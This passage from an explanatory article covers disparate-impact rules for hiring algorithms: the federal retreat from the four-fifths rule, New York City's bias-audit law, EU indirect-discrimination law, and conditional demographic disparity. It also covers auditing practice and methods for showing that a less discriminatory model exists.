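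The Transportation Department announced the next day that it was removing disparate impact from its civil rights regulations. The Office of Personnel Management deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from the federal hiring rules. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had put the withdrawal of the guidelines on its regulatory agenda. The EEOC has since sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Until a withdrawal becomes final, the four-fifths rule remains in the EEOC's regulations.

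Title VII itself has not changed. The opinion binds the EEOC but is not a court ruling, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion also leaves private and state-law claims in place. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM in June 2026 that courts were still citing the guidelines as the standard approach to evaluating hiring tests.

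Part of the disagreement is about incentives. An employer can always reach a ratio of 0.8 by hiring to a quota, so a rule that punished low ratios alone would encourage decisions based on race. Defenders of disparate impact can answer that a low ratio only starts a case, and that an employer can win at the second step by showing that its test is necessary. Employers may now stop calculating selection rates to avoid creating evidence. They would then be less likely to notice a test that excludes people for no good reason, and applicants could still sue.

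### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

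The employer must publish a summary of the results. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.60 and keep using the tool.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss a disparity in who gets interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top ten applicants, nine of whom are men, the ratio of actual selection rates is 0.11.

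Few employers have published audits. Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under it, and an outsider cannot tell whether a firm is ignoring the law or has no tool to audit. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

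### Context in European law

European Union law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) describes two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a company refuses to hire a woman because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height of 180 cm, for example, would exclude far more women than men. An employer may justify such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that no less harmful means would achieve it.

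European courts judge discrimination case by case. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that developers therefore cannot build a general legal test into software. They proposed giving judges a statistic called conditional demographic disparity, which compares people who are alike in some relevant respect. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, they separated measures that treat recorded outcomes as a neutral starting point, such as equalized odds, from measures that do not, such as demographic parity. They consider the second kind a better fit for EU law, which aims to correct existing inequalities and prevent new ones.

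Conditional disparity asks whether a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted. For women applying to a university department, one version is

women's share of rejected applicants − women's share of admitted applicants

The analyst calculates this for each department and averages the results, weighted by the number of applicants. A positive result means that women fare worse than men. Suppose a university has two departments of equal size:

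| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women among rejected | Women among admitted | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 480 of 800 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 17.9% | 21.3% | −3.4 |
| Psychology | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 78.9% | 83.3% | −4.4 |
| Whole university | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 58.3% | 38.8% | +19.4 |

The plain gap is 19 points in men's favour. But women have the higher admission rate in both departments, and the conditional disparity is 3.9 points in women's favour. The direction reverses because most women applied to the department that rejects most applicants. Fairlearn describes a similar case at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men had a higher admission rate overall, but only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men.

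The university can use the conditional figure to answer the charge that its departments preferred men, but the figure doesn't explain why psychology has so few places for its applicants, so it doesn't automatically clear the university of discrimination. The choice of what to hold constant can also determine the result in advance. If a company hires only people over 180 cm, men and women of the same height get the same decision, so holding height constant makes the disparity disappear. Yet the height rule is a textbook case of indirect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues would let the courts choose what to hold constant.

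### When parity and the conditional measure conflict

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tested whether training a model for parity also improves the conditional measure. They measured parity with the selection-rate ratio. Their conditional ratio compares the disadvantaged group's share of accepted people with its share of rejected people. Both ratios divide the lower figure by the higher, so 1 is perfect fairness. They held constant prior convictions in COMPAS, education in Adult, and grades in a set of American law school applications.

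| Data and attribute | Parity ratio, before → after | Conditional ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.58 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Adult, sex | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.62 |
| Adult, race | 0.39 → 0.73 | 0.07 → 0.49 |
| Law school, sex | 0.96 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| Law school, race | 0.51 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.71 |

Both measures improved on Adult and for race in the law school data. On COMPAS, parity improved slightly but the conditional measure got much worse, so defendants with similar records received more unequal predictions. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues see this as a possible sign of reverse discrimination. The ratio does not show which group was favored, so it cannot confirm this.

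Their reading of the difference between the two ratios is less reliable. They suggest that on Adult the difference is the part of the disparity that education explains. But before the intervention the conditional ratio was lower, so the disparity looked worse among people with the same education. The ratios are also on different scales. If a firm accepts 90 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, the parity ratio is 0.67. Women are 40% of those accepted and 80% of those rejected, which gives a ratio of 0.50. The two ratios differ even though nothing has been held constant.

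The study also shows how much depends on expert judgement, since the researchers worked without legal experts and chose the factors and the strength of the constraint themselves. They propose that EU law set a margin for such measures, and that developers who fall outside it are presumed to have discriminated. This would make it easier to bring a case, but the history of the four-fifths rule suggests that developers would soon treat staying within the margin as proof of fairness.

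### What an auditor can measure

Without outcomes for rejected applicants, an auditor can learn very little about true positive rates. In the lender's case, 270 of the 300 borrowers in group A repaid. If none of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 47%. For group B, the possible range is 28% to 100%. Without further assumptions, the auditor cannot tell which group has the higher true positive rate. Selection rates do not have this uncertainty, and Cen and colleagues give this as a reason that selection rates remain popular in disparate-impact cases.

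That advantage is a reason to begin with the gap, but auditors should also publish the number of applicants and selections in each group, so that readers can work out the gap, the ratio and the sampling error. They should also state who counted as an applicant. If a company advertises a job to 900 men and 100 women and hires 10% of each, the gap is zero, but 90% of the new staff are men.

Breaking the results down by job, site or department can reveal reversals like the one at the university. Fairlearn recommends this but warns that small subgroups and repeated comparisons produce false alarms. Auditors should therefore choose the breakdowns in advance and explain why it is legitimate to hold each factor constant. They should also record the threshold and the model version, since changing either can alter the selection rates. If outcomes such as repayment or job performance are available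 for the people selected, the report should include them too.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

When an audit finds a large gap, there is often reason to think another model could do the same job with a smaller one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, quote a 2024 article in which Emily Black and colleagues say that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. Black and colleagues want companies to be required to search for less discriminatory models before deployment. Under Title VII, however, the burden of finding one falls on the plaintiff, who rarely has the data or computing power to train an alternative to a large commercial model.

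Cen and colleagues propose a cheaper method: estimating whether a better model exists without training it. They look for the lowest prediction loss that a model can achieve at each size of gap. In simplified form, their result is

lowest loss = B + h(gap)

where h is a curve that depends on the data, and B is a number that shrinks as the model and its training set grow. A larger model moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. The plaintiff can therefore train small models with different fairness penalties, fit the curve to the best of them, and project it to the size of the employer's model. The formula has seven unknown constants, so as few as seven small models could be enough.

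Suppose the employer's model has a gap of 0.20 and a loss of 0.50. The plaintiff's best small models have losses of 0.56 at a gap of 0.20 and 0.57 at a gap of 0.10. If the formula predicts that a model of the employer's size would lower both losses by 0.08, a model with a gap of 0.10 could reach a loss of 0.49. That model would be less discriminatory than the employer's and, measured by loss, more accurate. The plaintiff would still need a sample of the employer's data and the approximate sizes of its model and training set for this calculation.

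So far the evidence comes from simulations. Cen and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial people with 20 features each and trained networks of several sizes. The predicted curves matched the results well but imperfectly, and different sets of constants fitted about equally well. Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because a real search usually misses the very best models, but they also suggest choosing a curve that lies below every observed result. If the plaintiff draws that curve too low, the calculation will imply that a better model is possible when nobody could build it.

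An employer could raise two further objections. The method uses the score gap, which can shrink in training while most of the gap in hiring decisions remains. The formula also allows the model to use a person's group as an input, which could expose the employer to a claim of intentional discrimination. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with an alternative that does not use group membership and has a smaller gap in hiring decisions.
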